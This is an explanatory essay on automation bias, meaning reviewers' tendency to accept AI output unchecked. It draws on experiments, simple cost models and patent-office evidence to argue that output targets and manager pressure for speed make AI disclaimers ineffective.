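# Automation bias in organisations: how pressure for speed can make AI disclaimers ineffective

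## What automation bias is and why it arises

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output with too little checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and have since looked for it in hospitals, armies and offices. In an ordinary case, a worker in a benefits office might open a file for which an AI system has already drafted the decision. A line at the foot of the screen reads "AI can make mistakes". The draft refuses the application because the applicant earned too much, but the system used income from the wrong year, and the right figure is in a document two clicks away. Forty cases are due in three hours, which leaves four and a half minutes for each. The draft looks like all the others that week, and the worker approves it.

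The company that supplied the system is its vendor, and the benefits office, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The worker is a front-line user, an employee who works directly with the output but did not choose the system or sign its contract. The line on the screen is a disclaimer, a statement in a contract, policy or screen that output may be wrong and that the user must check it. Forty cases by noon is an output target. The office also has human review, which means that no decision takes effect until a person approves it. As the reviewer, the worker can override the system by rejecting or changing its output. The disclaimer and human review protect the applicant only if the reviewer checks the output, which means comparing it with independent evidence before acting on it.

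Approving the refusal was a commission error: the worker acted on a wrong automated recommendation. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, for example when nobody in the same office checks a forged payslip that raised no alert. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, attributes both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

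Accepting output unchecked is often sensible, as when people use a calculator for long division. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the standard view in research on human operators that reliance is appropriate when trust matches the aid's actual reliability. How much checking is enough therefore depends on how often the system errs, how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes. One accepted error is weak evidence of bias, because a reviewer who reasonably checks one file in ten will let some errors through. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to give people easy access to good evidence against the output and count how often they follow the output anyway.

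Automation bias is related to complacency, in which a person supervising an automated process stops watching it closely and detects fewer faults than someone running the process by hand. Complacency leads mainly to omission errors, and some psychologists treat it and automation bias as aspects of the same phenomenon. The distinction is still useful, because a complacent operator has stopped looking, whereas a person with automation bias may see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway.

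People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which they reject automated advice in favour of their own judgment even when the advice is known to be better. This often happens after they have seen an algorithm err. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier work that people then turn against the algorithm even if it outperforms humans overall. The results can be as grave as those of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

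### The simulated-flight experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same task with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty undergraduates flew a basic simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when any of four gauges moved into a red zone. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, together included 100 events that needed attention.

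Half the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The researchers had programmed it to stay silent on six events and to give a wrong instruction on six others. They told these students that the aid was not completely reliable, which was in effect a disclaimer, and that the map and gauges on the same screen were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these as omission rates of 41 and 3 per cent. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65 per cent. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none.

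According to the NASA report, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without automation outperformed the others, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid itself was right on 88 events. Its users responded correctly to between five and six of its twelve failures on average, but they also mishandled about five of the events on which it was right, so their review added almost nothing to its accuracy.

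The students underestimated the aid's reliability but followed it anyway. It was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, and they put both figures at about 82 per cent. This casts doubt on the idea that a disclaimer works by informing people that a system is fallible, since these students already believed the aid was.

### Why people check too little

The simplest cause is that checking an aid's output takes more effort than accepting it. Skitka and her co-authors wrote that most people take "the road of least cognitive effort", and an aid makes this easier to do. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations of an AI's output reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. People may also treat the aid as a colleague, and they tend to work less hard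 when they share a task with others. In the flight experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors (correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors).

Beck and colleagues directly varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer. They paid 2,784 online workers to review greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table from a report and the AI's figure for a given year and category, and were asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, which let them decide where the errors fell. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and the AI's figure was wrong for four of those. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect,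 while the other half also had to type in the right one.

The extra typing reduced corrections, and more wrong figures got through. But participants also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, and there was no difference in accuracy in a statistical model that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent. The added effort made people more likely to accept the AI's figures, whether or not they were right. An office system that lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written reason for an override also makes accepting easier than rejecting. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions made anyone less accurate than they would have been alone.

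A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Among those who had answered a survey a week earlier, the people most sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

A second cause is the system's record of reliability. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A short record may not be enough to produce this effect. Beck's team made the first three AI figures either all right or all wrong, and the difference did not affect how people treated the next seven.

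Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper on recruiters, offers a small mathematical model of how reliability and effort interact. A recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good or bad, and *p* is the share of candidates who are good. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* measures the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the score is pure noise, and as *a* grows the score comes closer to the truth. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good equals

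*p* · *s*^(*a*−1) / ( *p* · *s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*) · (1−*s*)^(*a*−1) ).

The recruiter gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision. Looking into the case properly always reveals the truth but reduces that payoff by *C*, which is between 0 and ½. The recruiter will therefore look only when the chance that following the machine leads to a wrong decision is greater than *C*.

Suppose half the candidates are good, the machine gives one a score of 0.8, and the recruiter checks only when the risk of error exceeds 0.1, because checking takes effort. If the machine has a precision of 2, the candidate is good with probability 0.8. The risk of error is 0.2, so the recruiter checks and decides correctly. If the precision is 3, the probability rises to 0.94 and the risk falls to about 0.06. The recruiter now accepts the recommendation without checking and is wrong about one time in seventeen, so the better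 machine makes this decision less reliable. Over the whole range of precision, the joint accuracy of recruiter and machine first falls, then rises again as the machine nears perfection. This result depends partly on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth, but the mechanism requires neither that assumption nor faulty reasoning. The recruiter in the model calculates correctly, and checks too little only from the point of view of whoever suffers the consequences of the errors.

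Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 job applications. They had to pick out candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua could score their choices because the applications came from an international survey that had tested the people in them. One group worked alone. The others had an AI whose recommendations were right in about 75, about 85 or more than 99 per cent of cases, and the instructions included this figure. The first twelve applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

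Recruiters working alone spent about twenty seconds on each application. Those with the 75 per cent AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85 per cent AI spent no more time than those working alone. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI followed its advice about 74 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for those with the 75 per cent AI. So people stayed more alert with the weaker AI, but they did only slightly better with it. On a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, they came out ahead by about 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance. Their accuracy differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary for managers, calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time people spent but too strong for how well they chose.

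Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more serious problem, which is that recruiters using the better AI lost more accuracy by overriding good advice than they could have gained by paying closer attention. The AI's recommendations alone would have been right in 85 per cent of cases, but the recruiters were right in about 74 per cent. The same happened with the nearly perfect AI, whose users reached only about 85 per cent. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, which may have caused part of the effect. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the findings on time and effort.

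The task may be part of the explanation. A résumé is weak evidence of how someone will do on a mathematics test, so a recruiter who looked harder had little to find. The benefits worker, by contrast, can find the correct income in two clicks. Closer checking helps when the reviewer has independent information that the system ignored or misread, and a reviewer who has none may do best to leave the output alone.

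Anchoring is a third cause. People adjust too little from the first figure they see. Researchers measure the influence of advice by dividing how far a person moves from their first estimate by how far the advice was from that estimate. Someone who first estimates 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has a "weight of advice" of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, once alone and again, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate.

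Moving halfway towards good independent advice is reasonable, and the experts' estimates improved overall with the AI, though it did harm in particular cases. The researchers measured automation bias by counting the occasions on which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's, and put the rate at about 7 per cent. These experts had at least made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, whereas the benefits worker reads the draft first and never forms an independent view.

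The last cause is that errors are rare. Suppose the benefits system is wrong in one case out of fifty. A worker who checks all forty files will find less than one error on an average morning, and on about 45 per cent of mornings there will be none. Weeks of careful checking then look wasted, both to the worker and to anyone who counts finished cases. The errors that do occur are often plausible. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82 per cent of mistakes such as two confused digits, but only 31 per cent of those they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what counted. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gave the opinion that generative AI is "nearly accurate" and that people lose their suspicion over time, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

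### Whether the results carry over to people at work

Much of this evidence comes from people with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace and gave them problems they had no knowledge of or interest in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Other studies used people with relevant training but gave them tasks that were not part of their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the effect may come from participants who have no reason to review the output properly.

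The comparison covers few studies, and they differ in more than their participants. In many of the studies that found bias, participants made predictions, which are harder to verify than statements about the present. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to assume that a figure like 65 per cent, from students in a simulator, applies in a hospital or an insurance office. The 7 per cent among pathology experts is probably closer to the rate for skilled people on familiar work, and earlier medical studies that used the same measure found between 6 and 11 per cent. Kahn and colleagues also found that 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education, although they could not prove that training was the reason.

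However, expertise does not always protect people from automation bias. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they wrote afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The objection also helps the case it is meant to weaken. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, online workers check little because they want to finish many tasks quickly and gain nothing from care. An employer can put skilled staff in much the same position by counting finished cases and ignoring mistakes. The benefits worker may therefore behave more like a pathologist or more like an online worker depending on what the office rewards. No experiment described so far tests this directly.

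### The argument in four premises

The claim that pressure for speed makes AI disclaimers ineffective can be set out as follows.

1. People check reliable systems too little.
2. Output targets make each check more costly to the person who would carry it out.
3. Managers who want speed and little discussion discourage staff from questioning the output.
4. A disclaimer changes none of these conditions.

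Therefore the disclaimer goes unheeded: front-line users see it and act as they would have acted without it.

There is good evidence that people check automated recommendations too little, though the extent varies greatly with the person and the task. Dell'Acqua's model shows how a speed target could add to the problem. With the weaker machine in the example above, the recruiter checked because the risk of error, 0.2, was greater than the burden of checking, 0.1. If a deadline raises that burden to 0.25, the same recruiter accepts the recommendation without checking and is wrong one time in five. In practice, experiments with time pressure have found both more and less reliance on automation. The effect of managers is also uncertain, since they can ask for accuracy as well as speed, and making people answer for their accuracy has reduced errors in at least one experiment.

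The premise about disclaimers is the boldest of the four. In the model, a warning could work by raising the reviewer's estimate of the risk in the case at hand, by making the check quicker, or by making an error worse for the reviewer. "AI can make mistakes" appears under every draft, right or wrong, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide which ones to check. It doesn't make the check quicker either. It might make an error worse for the reviewer if it shifts the blame onto them, but only if someone later finds the error and traces it back.

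Skitka reports a follow-up experiment that partly supports the premise. The researchers added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half of the participants, but this did not change the number of errors. Training that told people they must verify every instruction produced no reliable improvement either. A third kind of training, which explained what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

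## How output targets and time limits reduce checking

A simple inequality shows where output targets and disclaimers enter a reviewer's decision. It is an illustration, not a finding about real reviewers. Suppose that a reviewer checks an output when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check finds the error, *L* is the loss the reviewer personally bears if the error gets through, and *c* is the value of the time the check takes. The left-hand side is the loss the reviewer can expect to avoid by checking. Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters is the special case in which a check always reveals the truth and the recruiter loses one unit for every wrong decision, so *q* and *L* both equal 1.

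Most of the harm from an error is not part of *L*. An applicant may lose a month's rent because of a wrong refusal, but the reviewer loses something only if somebody traces the error back to them. Suppose a system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, and a full check takes ten minutes longer than a glance and is 70 percentage points more likely to find an error. The reviewer benefits from the full check only if their own average loss from a missed error is more than 10 / (0.03 × 0.7) ≈ 476 minutes, or about one working day. If supervisors trace one missed error in ten, the reviewer's loss from each traced error has to be more than about ten working days.

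This calculation assumes that the reviewer has another use for the ten minutes. On a quiet afternoon there may be none, and *c* is then close to zero. An output target raises *c* because the reviewer could use that time to finish five more files by only glancing at them. A disclaimer doesn't change *c* and can at most change what the reviewer believes about *p* or *L*.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI, also accounts for the effort of redoing a task after finding an error. If redoing a benefits case takes half an hour, one discovered error takes as much time as fifteen glances, so a reviewer with a target has a reason not to look too closely at a doubtful file. In the model, checks can also require more effort as they go deeper. A quick look catches the obvious errors, while the rest may require a fresh calculation or an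 expert's opinion. A reviewer short of time will probably give up the deeper checks first.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A reviewer works 480 minutes a day. A full check takes 12 minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors, while a glance takes 2 minutes and catches 10 per cent. The system is wrong in 3 per cent of cases. The reviewer must at least glance at every case and spends all the remaining time on full checks.

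| Cases per day | Minutes per case | Share fully checked | Errors in the day's cases | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 60% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 4 | 20% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 240 | 2 | 0% | 7.2 | 6.5 |

Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes to get through 120 cases. If a glance takes two minutes and a full check takes twelve, the reviewer can fully check at most 24 cases and glance at the other 96.

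Some of the increase in missed errors comes from the larger number of cases. Four reviewers with 60 cases each would also get through 240 cases, but together they would miss about 3.5 errors, while a single reviewer with all 240 misses 6.5. Using one reviewer saves the employer three salaries but results in three more wrong decisions a day for the public.

The reviewer can fully check every case at 40 cases a day but none at 240. Between those volumes, each additional case adds 0.0312 missed errors, slightly more than the 0.03 errors an average case contains, because the reviewer will probably miss any error in the new case and the two minutes spent glancing at it leave less time to check the others.

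At 240 cases a day, this reviewer cannot make even one full check without missing the target, however seriously they take the disclaimer. The consequences of checking then depend on how the employer treats people who miss the target. At 120 cases a day, the reviewer has time for 24 full checks, but would need some indication of which files are doubtful to use those checks better.

Making checks quicker would help much more. If a full check took four minutes, the reviewer could check all 120 cases and would miss about 0.7 errors a day instead of 2.7. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a more elaborate model of how workers check AI output, similarly predicts that sources, tests and other aids to verification should reduce both the errors that get through and the total time spent. Greater accuracy in the AI should mainly save time, because workers who know its true error rate check less as the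 AI improves, so about as many errors get through as before.

The same model gives a reason to prefer warnings that exaggerate the AI's error rate. A worker who misjudges that rate by a factor *m* has a loss of *m* − 1 − ln *m*, where *m* is above 1 if the worker trusts the AI too much. The loss is 0.31 in the model's units for a worker who believes errors are half as common as they are, and 0.19 for one who believes they are twice as common. Overestimating the error rate therefore does less harm than underestimating it by the same factor, but only if the worker has time to act on the extra suspicion.

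The worked example probably overstates how well human review works, because real reviewers tire and some will finish early if they can. It also assumes that people respond sensibly to the time available, which needs to be tested in experiments.

### Whether people weigh the cost of checking

Some evidence suggests that people do make a rough calculation of this kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people overrelied on an AI less often when a bonus made the right answer worth more to them. People overrelied more often when the AI's explanations were harder to understand, so that engaging with the task took more effort. In a separate test, participants gave up money to have an AI's help with a harder task. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

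*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments with consistent results. Putting money at stake made people with access to AI advice more likely to answer correctly, and made those who could choose whether to see the advice ask for it much less often. The bonus in Beck's emissions experiment made no difference, but this is only weak evidence against the model, because a small prize that only one person in ten wins adds little to *L*.

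### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both time limits and rewards in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They describe surrender as a broader habit of dependence than automation bias, which they say concerns particular errors. But their experiments measured only outward signs of reasoning, such as answers, confidence and response times, so the results cannot show whether a person who followed the AI had stopped thinking or had thought briefly and agreed.

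Participants in all three studies solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Each puzzle appeared beside a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

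In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The rest consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 for those without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

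The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The people who consulted it on a given puzzle may also have been those who were stuck. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random. By that measure, a faulty chatbot led people to get about one more puzzle wrong in every seven.

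Study 2 added a time limit. Of 485 participants, 228 had thirty seconds for each puzzle, with a countdown on the screen, and 257 had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle. On that puzzle, the share of correct answers was 46.9 per cent without the limit and 32.6 per cent with it. On the others, it fell from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent. People who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it about as often with the limit (72.3 per cent of the time) as without it (74.6 per cent). But participants followed correct advice less often with the limit (67.4 per cent) than without it (80.3 per cent). This may be because reading the chatbot's reply used up some of the thirty seconds, and an unanswered puzzle counted as wrong.

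If time pressure simply made people defer to AI, they would have followed the faulty advice more. Shaw and Nave then pooled the data from all three studies and a small additional sample, and the result was closer to what they had expected. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, a time limit roughly tripled the odds that they followed its advice rather than overriding it and solving the puzzle correctly. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

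The two analyses may differ because the time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to correct the AI more than their willingness to disagree with it. Under the time limit, the share of correct overrides fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent, while the share of people who resisted the chatbot but gave another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 14 per cent. In terms of the inequality, a short deadline lowers *q*, the chance that a check succeeds. A manager who monitors human review by counting overrides would see little change, even though fewer of them were correct.

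In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent for those who had neither pay nor feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not merely become more suspicious. This is good evidence that people's tendency to accept advice carelessly can change.

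Even so, they followed the faulty chatbot more often than not. Their accuracy was 45.5 per cent with the chatbot and 64.2 per cent on the one puzzle without it. The study cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Money raises *L*, while feedback shows people that the AI is often wrong, which raises their estimate of *p*. Most offices could reward accuracy, but immediate feedback is harder to provide, because nobody in a benefits office knows at the time of approval whether the decision was correct.

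A summary for managers by Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people, but the puzzles differ considerably from office work. Participants were new to the task, worked through seven puzzles in one session, and could check an answer only by solving the puzzle themselves. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the research took place in controlled settings and that results may differ when people use the same AI repeatedly.

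### Pathologists with ten seconds

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure. The 28 experts, most with more than fifteen years' experience, assessed 20 images both alone and with the AI's estimate, each time with a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

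The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum needed for a common method of DNA sequencing. By that standard, the AI led an expert to change a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, the 7 per cent rate reported earlier, and a wrong answer to a right one in another 29. Its advice therefore slightly increased the number of wrong answers, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

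Of the 38 errors, 19 occurred in the 280 assessments under time pressure and 19 in the 280 without it. Rosbach and colleagues point out that they may have had too few cases to detect a difference. With only 19 errors in each group, a change of three or four percentage points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

They also report that the errors became more severe. The experts' estimates were off by an average of 19 percentage points in the 19 cases without time pressure and 28 points in the 19 cases with it. But the individual errors varied so widely that a gap this size between two small groups could be chance, and the researchers did not test it statistically.

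There is better evidence that the experts gave the AI more weight under the countdown. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Reliance on this measure fell by a similar amount, 0.06, with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under five years in the field to over fifteen.

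Giving the AI more weight was not necessarily a mistake. Without AI, the countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts with both the AI and a countdown therefore still made smaller errors on average than experts with neither. But even if relying on AI protects people from the effects of haste on average, it can leave them worse off when the AI is wrong.

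### When time pressure increases reliance

Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether people rely on machines more when they are short of time. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in simulated drone flights with the help of an automated aid, and those under time pressure depended on it more. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's when they had more time.

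The evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI advice is not robust, though some researchers regard the question as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of how much people depend on AI and tests it with a time limit. Forty people built web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, half of them given one hour and half given four. The paper argues that a valid measure should give higher scores to the people with one hour, because "robust evidence" shows that time pressure increases reliance on external tools.

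Time pressure may push people towards whichever answer is quickest to give, which would explain much of the disagreement. Someone who has already decided needs time to consider advice and change course, so a deadline favours the original decision. In the puzzle experiments, getting advice meant consulting the chatbot and reading its reply, and the countdown slightly reduced how often people did so. For a reviewer who opens a file and finds a finished draft, though, accepting the draft is the quickest option.

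In an experiment reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants looked for dangerous items in X-rays of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. When an automated aid gave its advice before they inspected the image, participants performed worse with the shorter time, as did those without an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, the shorter time did no measurable harm to their performance. In most conditions, though, people using the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

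*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reviews another experiment, in which people under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, with similar accuracy. Asking reviewers to form their own view before they see the draft may protect them from haste, but it takes longer, so output targets discourage it.

*Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) came closer than these countdown experiments to the conditions of an office with a backlog. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* They played service staff who recommended jokes to simulated customers after seeing how each customer had rated four other jokes. The study's published instructions describe five rounds of five minutes. In the busiest condition, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, and the queue was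 visible at the side of the screen. Participants earned money for jokes that customers liked and a bonus for serving customers quickly, counting the time they spent waiting. Participants could select an algorithm's recommendation by pressing one button.

Participants had no set time limit for each customer, but spending half a minute on one kept the others waiting and reduced the participant's bonuses, much as checking one file carefully leaves less time for the rest. *Algorithm Reliance* reports that under these conditions a heavier workload made people more willing to use the algorithm's advice. Participants with a heavy workload and the better of two algorithms worked especially quickly in later rounds, as they increasingly accepted its advice by default.

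Their recommendations did not get worse. People with the better algorithm made better recommendations than those with none, while people with the inferior algorithm did slightly worse. The experiment supports the idea that workload increases reliance, but it provides little evidence on whether workload makes people miss errors, because a joke recommendation is never strictly wrong and participants had no document that would have exposed a bad one.

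### Standing targets outside the laboratory

A countdown could reduce checking more than an output target does, or less. The reviewer in the worked example saves time on easy cases and spends it on hard ones, which a countdown on each case would prevent. But a reviewer facing a countdown gains nothing by finishing early, and the pressure ends when the session does. A target applies every day, so a worker has months to learn that skipping a check rarely has consequences. Discussing their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists normally feel pressed because they have many specimens to assess, not because a clock is running on each one.

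The best evidence on standing time allowances comes from the United States patent office and involves no AI. Examiners there decide whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they give a reason to reject it. Rejecting an application therefore takes more work than granting it, just as overriding an AI's draft takes more work than approving it.

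In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual patent examiners through their promotions, each of which cuts the expected hours per application by 10 to 15 per cent. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 has 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 has 23.4. The data covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. Within each technical field, supervisors generally assign applications at random, so senior examiners do not simply receive the stronger ones.

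With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer rejections for obviousness, and granted more patents. Rejections for obviousness take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Between GS-7 and GS-14, as the time allowed fell by about half, the grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the estimation method. In *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), a submission to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7.

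Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If junior examiners were instead rejecting good applications, more grants would not be a bad thing. But as examiners received these promotions, the patents they issued became less likely to be renewed by their owners or cited in later patents, which suggests that the additional ones were of lower quality.

The two highest promotions also give examiners the right to approve some or all of their own work without a supervisor's signature, which could make them more lenient. Earlier promotions don't give them this right, but examiners often pass through the lower grades quickly, so the effect of having less time is hard to separate from that of growing experience. Frakes and Wasserman found evidence against the explanation from experience: examiners granted fewer patents the longer they stayed at one grade,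 and the grant rate rose again when a promotion cut their review time.

The premise that each check makes an output target harder for the reviewer to meet is therefore well supported. It follows almost directly from the fixed length of the working day, and patent examiners' behaviour over many years in a real job was consistent with it. It is less certain whether a target also makes people accept more wrong output from an AI. Short deadlines made people worse at correcting a faulty chatbot and led pathologists to give an AI more weight, but neither experiment clearly showed that people followed wrong advice more often. Researchers have tested countdowns far more than standing targets, which may have larger effects because they can remove the time for checking altogether.

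Workplace output targets for staff who review AI output, such as those in insurance and software, have no comparison group. Frakes and Wasserman urged the patent office to run controlled experiments that vary how much time examiners get, and an employer could do the same with human review. It could place known errors among the AI's drafts, give similar teams 60 or 120 cases a day, and count the errors each team overrides.

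## How managers' wishes and the loss of discussion affect reviewers

A manager who sets an output target also shows staff which part of their work counts. By noon, the supervisor in the benefits office can see how many files each worker has closed, but not how many payslips anyone compared with a draft. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) found that when some of an employee's duties are easy to measure and others are hard, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

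### Counted output and uncounted checking

In the model, the employer cannot observe effort directly, only signals of it, such as a count of finished cases. The employee receives a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on the signals, and divides effort among the tasks to maximise pay minus the personal cost of the effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case where this cost depends only on total effort across the tasks.

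A reviewer's job fits this description. Suppose the reviewer spends *t*₁ hours a day finishing cases and *t*₂ hours checking them. The employer counts cases but not checks, and pays a bonus of *α* for each hour's worth of finished cases. The reviewer then chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

*α* · *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *C* is the cost of effort. Checking adds to the cost but not to the bonus.

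As an invented example, let *C* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ − 7)² / 2, so that the reviewer is content to work seven hours a day and minds each additional hour more than the last. Without a bonus, the reviewer works seven hours and gains nothing by favouring either task, so they may as well divide the day as the employer asks, say five hours on finishing cases and two on checking. With a bonus of 1, the reviewer works one hour more but spends all eight hours finishing cases and does no checking. A bonus of 0.1 would also end the checking, because moving an hour from checks to cases would still raise the reviewer's pay without any extra effort.

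Such an abrupt change is unlikely in real offices, since many people take pride in careful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom draw a more moderate general conclusion, that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for the employee's time. They use this to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output. One of their examples is the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected such pay to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina even gave pupils answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

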